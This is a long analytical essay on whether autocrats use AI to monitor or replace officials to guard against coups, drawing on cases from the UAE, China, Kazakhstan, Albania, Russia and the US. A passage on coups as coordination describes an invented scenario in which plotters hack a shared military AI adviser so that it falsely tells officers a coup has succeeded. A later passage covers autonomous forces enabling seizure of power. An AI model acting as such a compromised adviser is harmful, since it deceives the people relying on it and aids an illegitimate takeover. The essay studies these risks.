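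A careful plotter stays out of the records. Lian and Anastasopoulos describe citizens who use coded language or leave their phones at home, and officials can do the same. Corruption in public contracts is harder to hide because it nearly always leaves a paper trail. Even so, Feng Jiang admitted that he had worried about the data his tender would leave behind but went ahead anyway, according to Xiong's *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, a blog post sympathetic to the party.

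An honest official who is being monitored is safest doing as little as possible. The Chinese Communist Party admits that its purges have made many officials reluctant to act decisively. In the first eleven months of 2025 it punished more than 140,800 people for offences connected with inaction, recklessness or deceit, while Xi assured officials that the party could tolerate honest mistakes. The purges extend well beyond AI monitoring, but an AI system that flags unusual decisions gives officials the same reason to avoid making them. This defeats part of the purpose of monitoring, which was to let the ruler risk employing capable people.

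### Does surveillance deter plots or hasten them?

Surveillance makes a plot less likely to succeed, which should deter it. But it also makes loyal officials afraid of being accused, and a frightened official may move against the ruler first because, as Svolik argues, no court will protect him. De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing can provoke coup attempts suggests that a defensive measure can backfire in this way. Neither of them studied AI monitoring, and the Chinese figures count thieves rather than plotters, so there is no good evidence yet on whether AI surveillance would deter more plots than it provokes.

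AI surveillance can discourage officials from plotting if it lowers a plot's chance of success. In the earlier example of a vizier, which uses invented payoffs, staying loyal is worth 4 to him, a successful plot 6 and a failed one 0. A plot with an even chance of success is worth 3 on average, so he stays loyal. If surveillance cuts that chance to 40%, the plot is worth only 2.4, and he has even less reason to join.

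The official also risks being wrongly accused by the system and destroyed by the ruler. If that risk is q, loyalty is worth 4 × (1 − q), and he stays loyal only while q is below 40%. Suppose the system checks every official once a month and its errors are independent from month to month. With the medium threshold, a loyal official has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so he still prefers loyalty. With the low threshold, his chance is 72%, and he does better by plotting. In practice, the same people would probably set off the alarm repeatedly, which would make most officials safer than in this calculation and put a few in much greater danger.

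A ruler can reduce the fear by responding to an alarm with a private warning, as the authorities did with most of the people Zero Trust caught. This is sensible for a petty thief but dangerous for a suspected plotter, who would then know he is running out of time. The ruler could instead arrest suspects immediately, but at the medium threshold about eleven loyal officials would go to prison for every plotter, and their colleagues would notice.

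### When is monitoring enough?

In the previous section's worked example, monitoring halved a capable official's chance of successful betrayal to 5% and cut the ruler's yearly risk to 6.9%, but only because the official did his job as well as before. If surveillance makes him so cautious that he defeats only 60% of outside threats instead of 90%, the ruler's risk rises to 12.6%:

1 − (1 − 0.20 × 0.40) × (1 − 0.05) = 1 − 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.126

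That is worse than leaving the capable official unwatched, and worse than the 10.9% with a mediocre official. The ruler would now accept an AI replacement with up to a 7.2% yearly chance of bringing him down, instead of about 3.0%. In this example, watching the capable official is better than hiring a mediocre one only if the capable official still defeats at least 69% of threats while being watched.

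Monitoring officials with AI is most likely to remove the need to replace them in work such as procurement, subsidies and land deals. Misconduct in these areas is common and leaves records, and the ruler can survive a few monitoring errors. Monitoring is least useful against a conspiracy among his closest subordinates, which is rare and may leave no record. If false alarms frighten these subordinates or make them useless, the ruler has more reason to want an AI system that can replace them.

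Replacing an official with AI doesn't fix bad data, though. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the Chinese party's control of society still rests on neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations. An AI system that took over a district chief's job would need information from many of the same people, who could mislead it as they misled him. Officials would also resist replacement more than they resisted Zero Trust, because they would lose their salaries as well as the illicit income that Zero Trust threatened.

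## Where are governments handing officials' work to AI, and is fear of subordinates the reason?

Officials have good reason to resist replacement, but several governments have announced that AI will do much of their work. It can be hard to tell from a press release whether a leader has only promised this, a pilot is running under human supervision, or AI has fully replaced an official. By late November 2026, promises were common and pilots were spreading, but there was no known case of a government giving AI the post of an official who could have threatened its leader.

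### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious programme. It is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. The ruler of Abu Dhabi, Mohamed bin Zayed, is president, and the ruler of Dubai, Mohammed bin Rashid, is prime minister and chairs the Cabinet. In June 2025 the prime minister announced that a national AI system would join the Cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Its Cabinet membership was advisory, so no minister had to give up a seat.

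On 23 April 2026 he set a much larger goal: to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years to "agentic AI", which carries out a series of actions with little or no human input at each step. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, describes a plan for "autonomous execution and decision-making" that would cut operating costs, raise productivity and speed up services. The government would assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopted the agents. Mansour bin Zayed, the president's brother, oversees the programme, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that runs it.

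It is unclear how to measure the UAE's target of having agentic AI power half of government operations. Suppose a ministry has 100 procedures, and in 50 of them an AI agent checks the form and drafts a reply for an official to sign. The ministry could say it had met the target even though every official still had a job. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, says he thinks 50% is achievable if it means services in which AI assists, especially simple ones that many people use. He expects concerns about trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

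The first steps fit his reading. In May the Cabinet chose the first phase of services, which covers citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) also reports that each ministry would form a team, led by its minister, to carry out the change, and that the government would train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. A government that planned to dismiss most of these people soon would have little reason to train them all. But training can also prepare for later cuts, since employees who teach an agent to do their work leave a record of how to do it without them.

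More than 400 ministers and senior officials then met at a retreat in Abu Dhabi, where the government rolled out early agents for public services, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop to launch a part of the programme that deals with work closer to the top, including strategy, policy, "foresight and strategic intelligence", government structure and performance measurement. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) gives the organisers' principle as "human leads, AI enables". The workshop covered timelines and ways of classifying tasks, so it began the planning for this work but did not hand the work to agents.

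The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor, which the prime minister launched on 2 September, comes closer than any other system in these countries to doing a political adviser's job. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) describes it as already in use. Its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations to ministers. The system also weighs proposals against national priorities and connects them to past Cabinet decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

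The Advisor's second function is to follow up on decisions and how ministries carry them out. To check whether a minister has done what the Cabinet agreed, a prime minister would normally have to ask the minister or send somebody to look. The Advisor could give him another source, as long as the minister's own staff don't supply all of its data. So the system may turn out to be at least as useful for monitoring ministers as for replacing advisers.

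At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing decisions with the support of AI agents and the Advisor, so that work could continue without interruption. How much power this shifts depends on which decisions it covers. The specialists quoted in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) say ministers keep their judgement and accountability, though one expects AI to move from supporting decisions to helping carry them out. The specialists belong to a national training programme and the state news agency published their comments, so the comments are better evidence of official policy than of what happens in Cabinet meetings.

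On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole programme. It aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This is weaker than the talk of autonomous decisions in April, because a human could approve every action in a process that AI supports, though the difference may only be one of translation. The strategy also aims to halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of their results by 90%. The second target would be hard to check without knowing how quality is measured.

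The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a common platform on which federal bodies can build, run and share their agents. It has a single secure point of access, and the government wants at least 90% of its agents to run on secure government infrastructure. Two days later the government named 17 Emirati and foreign partners for the platform (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). Members of the public will use a personal assistant called Mira from March 2027, starting with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

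Seven months into the two-year period, the UAE was using an advisory system at the top of government and some early agents in public services. Much of the rest was still a plan. Gunitsky writes that under the April announcement, autonomous agents "would take over half of federal government operations". That is a fair reading of what the prime minister said in April, but it goes further than the November strategy.

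### Russia and Kazakhstan

Russia has made bolder claims but has fewer results. According to Gunitsky, Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, said in Moscow in 2025 that AI could replace half of Russian officials or slightly more. This was an opinion about what the technology could do, and a minister responsible for digital technology has an obvious interest in a high estimate.

Simonyan's artificial presenters at RT are closer to replacement, because a program reads the news in place of a person. She liked that they saved money and could not get into trouble with the police. Her second reason suggests that human staff are a political nuisance in Russia. But a human presenter has no troops, budget or ministry. A presenter can embarrass the Kremlin for a few seconds on live television, and the state already had cheaper defences against that, such as a short broadcasting delay.

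In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. The post is important because the fund holds the state's stakes in oil, uranium, railways and other industries. This goes further than the UAE's advisory member, but SKAI has only one vote and the human directors can outvote it. The state also owns the fund and can change its board whenever it likes, so if the president distrusted a director, he could remove him without needing AI to fill the seat.

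A year later, Kazakhstan's vice-minister for AI and digital development, Bakhtiyar Mukhametkaliyev, said the government's aim was to improve efficiency, not to replace officials. He was answering journalists who asked at a press conference on 6 October 2026 whether officials feared for their jobs, as Tastanova (2026) reports in *Бюрократия на автопилоте*, for the newspaper *Vremya*. The government wants to make its processes up to 30% more efficient. Officials spend much of their time answering instructions from above, checking information and getting other departments to sign off on documents. AI would find the information, summarise it and draft the replies.

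A denial like this proves little by itself, since no government would want to tell its officials that their jobs were about to disappear. The list of tasks is better evidence, because a government planning to replace disloyal officials would not start by automating the summaries they write for one another, although it might replace the officials later.

### Local government in China

In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, began using 70 "digital employees", which Chinese media called AI civil servants, for 240 kinds of task. They ran on DeepSeek's language model, and their tasks included correcting the format of official documents, sorting residents' requests and preparing drafts. Futian claimed that they cut document review time by 90%, but nobody outside the district government seems to have checked that figure.

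The district's rules describe these systems as assistants and require each one to have a human "guardian", an official who answers for what it does. Investigators remain in charge of the corruption alerts in Zhejiang on the same principle. The name "AI civil servant" is therefore misleading, because the Futian systems have no rank, cannot sign a decision and cannot go to prison for a corrupt one. The official who bears that responsibility is still in his post.

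These deployments came within weeks of DeepSeek's release of a cheap and capable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many other local governments installed it in the same weeks. In early 2025, district offices across China all gained access to the same free model, and their leaders could see that the central government approved of it. That explains the simultaneous adoption better than a new fear of clerks in every office would.

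### Albania's AI minister

Elected governments have been adopting similar systems, though their leaders don't depend on the loyalty of armed subordinates the way an autocrat does. If these governments have other reasons for adopting the systems, autocrats may too, so fear of a coup is less necessary to explain what autocrats do.

Albania's Diella is the most famous example. It began as a virtual assistant on the country's government services portal, and from April 2025 it could also issue digitally sealed documents, such as family certificates, within seconds. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it minister of state for artificial intelligence and gave it a role in public procurement, where corruption has long been a problem for the country and for its application to join the European Union.

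In a recorded speech to parliament, Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress, said it had "no ambitions or personal interests". Those qualities would also appeal to an autocrat who fears that his generals will stage a coup, but Rama was advertising them because he was worried about procurement officials taking bribes. Voters and honest bidders gain from a clean tender, whereas only the ruler needs a general who is loyal to him personally.

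Enio Kaso, who helped design Diella at the National Agency for Information Society, described the plan in an interview for WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). Diella would help draft the terms of a contract, suggest which bidders should be eligible and estimate the maximum price from tax, customs and past contract data. A human would have to approve each suggestion and would remain responsible for it. So even as planned, Diella would only assist officials, who might have the personal ambitions that it lacks.

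A year later, Diella had not started this work in earnest. The director of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications (ABC Color, *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo*, 2026). Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court to rule on who is responsible for Diella's decisions. The actress who lent the avatar her face and voice has sued the government, because she had agreed to play an assistant, not a minister.

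Prosecutors are also investigating the agency that built and runs Diella. They suspect that its managers rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, allegedly in return for bribes, and a court has put the director under house arrest. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, according to 24 ore, an Albanian news site summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, and no court has convicted anyone. There is no sign that anybody misused Diella itself. Rama wanted to take tenders away from officials he couldn't trust, but the people who built the replacement are now suspected of the same offence, so an autocrat who replaced officials with AI might still depend on people he couldn't trust.

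Rama continued to defend Diella in September 2026, telling the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama: Krijuam Diellën* (2026) reports. In November he announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement tasks. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him promising that anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand. Albania is also testing AI in its administration, starting with legal departments, according to Actualno's *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект* (2026). These trials may matter more than Diella, though they have received far less attention.

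### The United States

The United States is a harder comparison because President Donald Trump has been open about distrusting his officials. He accused career civil servants of obstructing his first term, and on his first day back in office in January 2025, he signed an order to make it easier to dismiss those who influence policy. More than 300,000 people left the federal government that year, most of them by resigning or retiring. Supporters call this accountability to an elected president, and critics call it a purge of independent officials. On either view, one of the president's aims was to stop disobedience.

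The federal government was adopting AI at the same time. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, gave about 1,500 employees a chatbot for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising text. Two months later Wired reported that a recruiter connected with Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, was hiring people to deploy AI agents across federal agencies. The recruiter claimed to have identified more than 300 kinds of job standardised enough for agents, and he spoke of freeing at least 70,000 employees for other work within a year.

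The recruiter's number was a target, and the chatbot was an assistant. Officials left before AI was ready to do their work. A leader can dismiss officials he distrusts, leave their posts empty or appoint loyalists more quickly than he can build AI agents. AI becomes useful to him afterwards, when he needs the work of the departed officials done. A government can therefore distrust its officials and also automate their work, even if distrust was not why it bought the AI.

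### Testing the motive

Leaders' stated reasons cannot settle whether fear drives adoption, because an autocrat who bought AI out of fear of his interior minister would be unlikely to admit it. The pattern of adoption is more useful evidence. If leaders adopt AI to protect themselves from coups, it should reach sensitive posts before permit offices, arrive sooner in personalist regimes than in others, and follow plots or purges.

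| Country | Who controls appointments | Where AI has gone | Who keeps the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Ruling families | Public services; advice to the Cabinet | Ministers on policy; unclear for routine services |
| Russia | One man | News presenting | Television managers |
| Kazakhstan | Mainly the president | A state fund's board; drafting and summaries | Human directors and officials |
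| China | The Communist Party, and increasingly its leader | Paperwork in local offices | A responsible official |
| Albania | An elected government | Services to citizens; procurement in development | The official who accepts a suggestion |
| United States | An elected president, within legal limits | Drafting and office work | Officials |

None of these countries has publicly replaced people with AI in the posts from which insiders stage coups, such as the command of a guard unit or the leadership of a security service. They first used AI for work permits and document formats. The Cabinet AI Advisor and SKAI are partial exceptions because they were given high-level roles early, but the ministers and directors they advise or sit beside have kept their posts.

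In the public record, governments hand permit processing to AI first. This counts against fear of subordinates as the main motive, though less than it seems to. AI is better at processing forms than at running a security service, so a ruler who is afraid of his generals might still begin with permits. He might also want to test the technology where a mistake would annoy applicants rather than risk a mutiny. Governments also publicise a new passport service but keep quiet about an AI system in the ruler's own office, so the public record would show permits first even if both uses began at the same time.

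If a government begins with permits, that is evidence against fear as the motive, but it is far from ruling fear out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme driven by fear would visibly begin with permits 40% of the time, and one driven by cost 90% of the time. Someone who thought the two motives equally likely should then lower the probability of fear from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.90), or about 31%, after seeing a government begin with permits.

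A more specific reason for doubt is that the UAE's rulers have historically had most to fear from their relatives. In 1966 Zayed, the father of the present president, replaced his own brother as ruler of Abu Dhabi with the family's support. In 1987 the ruler of Sharjah briefly lost power to his brother. Automating the passport office would not protect a ruler from his relatives. The ruling family has put the president's brother in charge of the AI programme, much as the coup-proofing regimes Quinlivan studied gave their most sensitive posts to relatives. The family seems to regard control of the AI agents as a job for a trusted relative rather than a way to avoid relying on relatives.

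Comparing kinds of regime supports the same conclusion, but the comparison rests on very few countries. The most ambitious programme is in the UAE, which is a federation of ruling families and not a typical personalist regime. Russia is a much clearer case of one-man rule, and it has produced only a minister's estimate and some AI television presenters. Wealth could explain this difference as easily as the absence of fear could. The UAE has money, modern digital services and good access to foreign technology, whereas many personalist rulers govern poor countries that would struggle to build a working online tax system. A fair test would compare countries with similar incomes and digital services, but there are too few programmes so far to do this.

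Timing is a better test of whether fear is the reason, because two of these countries have had serious scares. In January 2022, protests over fuel prices in Kazakhstan turned into violence that killed more than 200 people. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called it an attempted coup. The authorities arrested Karim Massimov, who had headed the National Security Committee, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years for treason and an attempt to seize power. Tokayev had good reason to want a security chief without ambitions, but he replaced Massimov with another person. The AI director joined the wealth fund's board almost four years later.

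In June 2023 Prigozhin's mercenaries marched towards Moscow. Within weeks Russian legislators passed a law allowing the National Guard to have heavy weapons. The Guard was separate from the army and commanded by a former bodyguard of Putin's, so this was traditional counterbalancing. Shadayev's remark about replacing half of the country's officials with AI came about two years later and was not about soldiers.

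But AI agents could not have done a security chief's job in 2022 or 2023, so these cases show only what frightened autocrats do when they can't replace an official with AI. China doesn't answer the question either, because its leaders have been purging officials continuously since 2012, so any new AI system there comes after one purge and before another.

Nearly all of the programmes above date from 2025 and 2026, in monarchies, one-party states and democracies alike. The supply of capable AI explains this timing better than plots against leaders do, because the leaders faced different threats in those two years but could all buy the same rapidly improving models.

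### Evidence from surveillance

The best evidence that political fear can drive an autocracy to buy AI comes from research on protest in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI, and found that local police bought more of it after unrest. The purchases also seem to have curbed protest. Good weather tends to bring protesters onto the streets, but it did so less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

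The threat in that study comes from citizens, and the police who bought the AI were using it to keep order for the regime. A ruler who fears disloyal insiders may also fear the police chief who operates the cameras. *AI-tocracy* shows that an autocracy will buy AI in response to a political threat, but it doesn't show whether the ruler will use AI to replace the people who serve him. Its method would suit that question. A researcher could collect dates of purges and failed plots in many regimes and see whether the ministries involved bought more AI in the following months than similar ministries elsewhere.

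The study also found that companies with police contracts later developed more software, including products for private customers. A government that buys facial recognition because it fears protests may therefore end up with a stronger AI industry, which gives it an economic reason to buy more.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that the features of AI systems that enable authoritarian practices appear in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. One such feature is police use of ordinary administrative data. The researchers had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. They followed six systems from conception to use: number-plate cameras in the United States, police facial-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, the Israeli military's targeting system Lavender, the police platform used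 against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Sfera, the facial-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro.

This makes it risky to infer an autocrat's motive from his purchase of a system, because an elected government may have bought something similar. But the study can't rule out that regime type affects how often governments buy such systems or how badly they abuse them, because Sania and colleagues chose the six for already using AI and having enough public documentation. Most of the six are tools for watching, identifying or targeting people outside the government, and none was meant to replace a ruler's officials.

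A government's reason for adopting a system may be sincere and still tell us little about how the system will be used a few years later. Moscow introduced Sfera to make paying for the metro easier, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Aldane's *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority* describes a new national body that will bring together public data, AI and other digital capabilities. This would make services more convenient, but it would also help a future ruler find out which officials were meeting one another.

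Even when a human keeps the final decision, he may barely check the AI's suggestion. The Israeli military says that analysts check Lavender's targets against legal criteria. But investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. Checking a tender or a work permit is a very different task, but officials who must get through hundreds of files quickly may approve suggestions in the same way. The AI would then be making much of the decision, although the official would keep his post and take the blame for mistakes. A count of abolished posts could easily miss this kind of replacement.

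### Cost, prestige, corruption and investment

Ordinary motives explain most of what governments have done. A government that wants to save money will begin with simple services that many people use, because each AI agent saves the most labour there. The UAE's first phase and Kazakhstan's plans for drafting and summaries both seem to fit this pattern. Time savings are also easy to count, which helps a minister who is assessed on how fast he adopts AI.

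Prestige explains the features of these projects that saving money does not. Diella did not need a ministerial title to issue family certificates, and Samruk-Kazyna could have used its AI as an analyst without giving it a vote. Both announcements made news around the world because they were firsts. The Emirati prime minister likewise promised that his government would be the first to deploy AI agents on this scale. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told ABC Color's news agency that Diella was for now little more than promotion for the government, an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name. Leaders can get most of the prestige from the announcement, which may be why the work often lags far behind.

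In the UAE, the desire for prestige is hard to separate from the desire for investment. The country wants to be a global centre for AI, and a government that uses AI agents everywhere gives technology companies a customer and a place to show what their products can do. The prime minister announced the FedAI platform in the same statement as the country's latest foreign investment figures. If his main worry were disloyal officials, he would have less reason to invite 17 partners to help build the system and to publicise how many there were.

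Concern about corruption is the motive closest to fear of subordinates. Rama distrusts officials who award contracts, and Chinese investigators distrust officials who might claim a dead man's pension. In both countries, leaders want AI because people in government have interests of their own. The UAE's follow-up on ministers' decisions addresses a milder problem, that subordinates agree to something in the Cabinet and then don't act on it. These are all principal-agent problems, as a coup is, and a ruler may face them far more often.

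They call for different AI systems, however. An AI that spots inflated prices or overdue decisions makes a government work better but leaves its officials in place, and even an honest and diligent official can be dangerous to an autocrat. By the logic of Egorov and Sonin's model, better information could make a vizier more dangerous, so a ruler who cared more about coups than waste would be cautious about giving every minister an excellent AI adviser. The UAE has given its ministers 32 AI advisers, which suggests that its rulers either are not very worried about their ministers or expect to see whatever the ministers ask the AI.

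## Does replacing officials reduce the risk of a coup while soldiers and police are still human?

An autocrat who automated every ministry could still be overthrown by a colonel with a few hundred soldiers. None of the programmes described so far puts AI in command of troops, so they may not reduce the main danger. How much this objection matters depends on how much soldiers and police need help from civilians to carry out a coup.

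### Who stages coups?

Svolik's broad count of coups does not separate soldiers from civilians. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, covers only military coups, so its totals don't measure how often civilians removed a ruler without the army's help. Singh compiled 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. About half of the attempts failed. He sorts them by whether the plotters were top commanders, middle-ranking officers or ordinary soldiers, and a review in Australian Outlook notes that higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed.

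The success rate is also a poor guide to how dangerous a group is. In Capozza's model (*When Coups Win*, 2026), plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore reflects the odds that plotters will accept, and we can learn little from it about the regime they attack. He argues that this is why the rate stays near one-half even as coups become rarer, and why it is highest for the plotters with the least firepower. Presumably a palace insider without troops waits until he is nearly certain of winning, while an officer with tanks will act on worse odds.

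In Capozza's model, a plotter's weight comes from arms, command and proximity to the ruler. Replacing a private secretary with AI could therefore remove a real threat, because he is close to the ruler even though he commands no soldiers. Replacing passport office clerks would not reduce the threat, since they have none of these sources of weight.

Most serious plots need more than one of these. Party leaders organised Khrushchev's removal in 1964, and the party's Central Committee approved it. But the plotters had first won over the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, which controlled Khrushchev's guards. If AI had replaced the party leaders, Khrushchev would have had fewer rivals, but he would still have needed the KGB to protect him.

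### Coups as coordination

Most of the officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side of a coup they joined, according to a review of his work in War on the Rocks. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they joined the side that seemed more likely to win. Singh rejects two common explanations of why coups succeed. One is that the stronger force wins, as in a battle. The other is that officers support the side whose politics they prefer, as in an election.

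Game theorists call a coup a coordination game because each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a colonel gets 0 if he ends up on the losing side, 10 if he wins with the president and 8 if he wins with the plotters. If p is the probability that the coup succeeds, joining it is worth 8p and resisting it is worth 10 × (1 − p). He joins once p is above 10/18, or about 56%. A colonel with no preference between the two sides would join at 50%. The first colonel's clear preference for the president therefore raises his threshold by only about six percentage points, and a convincing rumour could change his estimate of p by more than that.

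The same ten colonels could therefore all join a coup or all resist it. Each is safer doing what he expects the others to do. Singh draws here on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. News that the president has fled will sway a colonel only if he also believes that the other colonels have heard it and will act on it.

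Plotters try to bluff the other commanders into thinking that most of the army has already changed sides, which Singh calls "making a fact". A chief of staff can do this by calling a meeting, whereas a captain may have to seize a radio station.

Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is a smaller problem for Singh's theory than it first appears. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* criticises Singh for putting too much weight on control of information, and points out that the Turkish plotters failed even though they took over the national broadcaster. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan still appeared on a private channel by video call and urged his supporters to take to the streets, so undecided officers could see that he was free and fighting back. The case shows that plotters can no longer control information just by seizing the state television station.

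AI could make this kind of bluff easier. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few of them hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Human staff officers would have given conflicting answers, and some would have phoned friends in other units to check. A ruler who replaces many military advisers with copies of one system therefore gives plotters a single channel for convincing officers that a coup has succeeded, though while he controls it, he can use it to convince them that a coup is failing.

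### What civilian insiders contribute

Soldiers can seize a palace without civilians, but civilians can help by supplying information, money, communications and legal cover. A private secretary knows when the ruler is ill and where he will sleep. A finance official can find money to pay wavering units. If AI managed the ruler's schedule and ran the payroll, plotters would lose the help of both officials, unless they controlled the AI.

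A coup that looks legal gives other officials and officers an excuse to obey the new ruler. In November 1987, Tunisia's prime minister, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, had seven doctors certify that the elderly president, Habib Bourguiba, was unfit to govern. The constitution made the prime minister his successor. Ben Ali was a former general and also had the security forces behind him, but the doctors' certificate probably spared him a fight, because officers could accept him without joining an open mutiny. He could not have taken power this way if Bourguiba's prime minister had been an AI system with no right to succeed him.

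The plotters who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 had almost all the help that insiders can give a coup. They included the Soviet vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers and the head of the KGB. They cut the telephone lines at Gorbachev's holiday home, announced that he was ill and had the vice-president take over. They also controlled state television, but its evening news still showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, standing on a tank and denouncing them. The coup collapsed within three days.

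The television journalists' disobedience helped the leader the plotters had detained. An official who can refuse the ruler's orders can also refuse a usurper's, and a ruler who replaces such officials with AI gives up that protection. An AI system running the broadcaster might obey anyone with the right password.

Suppose a ruler faces a 10% yearly risk of losing power to a coup, with soldiers acting alone accounting for five percentage points, soldiers who need civilian help for four, and civilians acting without soldiers for one. Replacing every civilian insider with AI that never failed the ruler would, at best, halve his risk to 5%. The reduction would be smaller in practice because some of the soldiers who had needed civilian help would find other ways to get what the civilians had supplied.

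The benefit would also disappear if replacing officials angered the army enough to double the risk of a coup by soldiers acting alone. This could happen because civilian insiders often have allies in the army. In November 2017 Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, sacked his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, a potential rival with close ties to the army. The sacking gave soldiers a reason to act. A week later the commander of the armed forces publicly demanded an end to the purge of the ruling party, and soldiers then put Mugabe under house arrest. He resigned after his party turned against him and parliament began to impeach him, and Mnangagwa replaced him.

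### The last-mile problem

A ruler also needs soldiers and police to carry out his orders in ordinary times, which is the subject of Lian's last-mile argument. An AI system can identify a protest organiser, but the policeman who has to arrest her might not do it. Lian expects autocrats' costs to rise in unexpected ways.

Better surveillance is one way this could happen, because it creates more orders. If a system finds ten times as many offenders, the police would have to make ten times as many arrests, many for trivial offences and some of innocent people. They may obey the first hundred orders and then start to ignore later ones.

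Iran's experience shows that AI surveillance can detect disobedience without stopping it. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke the dress code. Women continued to defy it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces. As Lian and Anastasopoulos describe, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras didn't prevent the uprising, so the regime still needed people who were willing to shoot protesters, and it found enough of them.

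AI can reduce shirking more easily than open refusal. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root out bureaucrats who slow-walk orders, leak or refuse to cooperate. The same tools could catch a policeman who always arrives after the protesters have left, but a human still has to punish him. A ruler can easily punish one reluctant sergeant, but he needs an obedient battalion to punish a reluctant one. Knowing exactly who was disobeying didn't help the coup plotters in Moscow in 1991, when officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

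Rulers have long tried to solve this problem by hiring foreign guards, who have fewer ties to the crowd and to local politicians. Gunitsky calls such guards the oldest coup-proofing device. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by Erik Prince, an American security contractor, half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. These guards offered some of what autocrats now hope to get from machines, but they could still demand higher pay or go home.

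The enforcers who keep a regime in power may also end up running it. Iran set up its Revolutionary Guards as a second armed force beside the regular army. In 2026 the American and Israeli war against Iran turned them from the regime's main tool of coercion into "the regime itself", in the words of Journal of Democracy's *Editor's Note*. The war explains their rise better than the repression in January does, but a civilian government that relied on AI clerks would have been no better able to stop them.

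### Could machines replace the soldiers?

One objection is that soldiers won't always be human. Forethought argues that someone who commands fully autonomous forces could use them without persuading any soldier to cooperate. There would also be far fewer officers, so a coup's success would depend less on which side officers expected to win.

Automating even part of the army could deter officers from joining a coup. Suppose a coup succeeds only if six of the ten units around the capital join it or stand aside, and the ruler replaces three of the units with machines that always defend him. The plotters then need six of the seven human units. Knowing this, each colonel will think the others less likely to join, and so be less willing to join himself. The effect reverses if the plotters gain control of the machines, since they would win three units at once.

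This reply assumes AI much more advanced than today's, including systems that can control robots capable of fully replacing soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years, though it acknowledged broad disagreement. Automating paperwork requires much less advanced AI. A system that drafts excellent policy memos cannot search a building or guard a prisoner, so a ruler may be able to automate his ministries many years before his army.

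By 2025, some drones in the war in Ukraine could steer themselves over the last stretch to a target after a human operator had chosen it, which helped when jamming cut the radio link. In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. The machines had replaced the infantry in the assault, but people controlled them from a distance, so the brigade still had to trust its operators.

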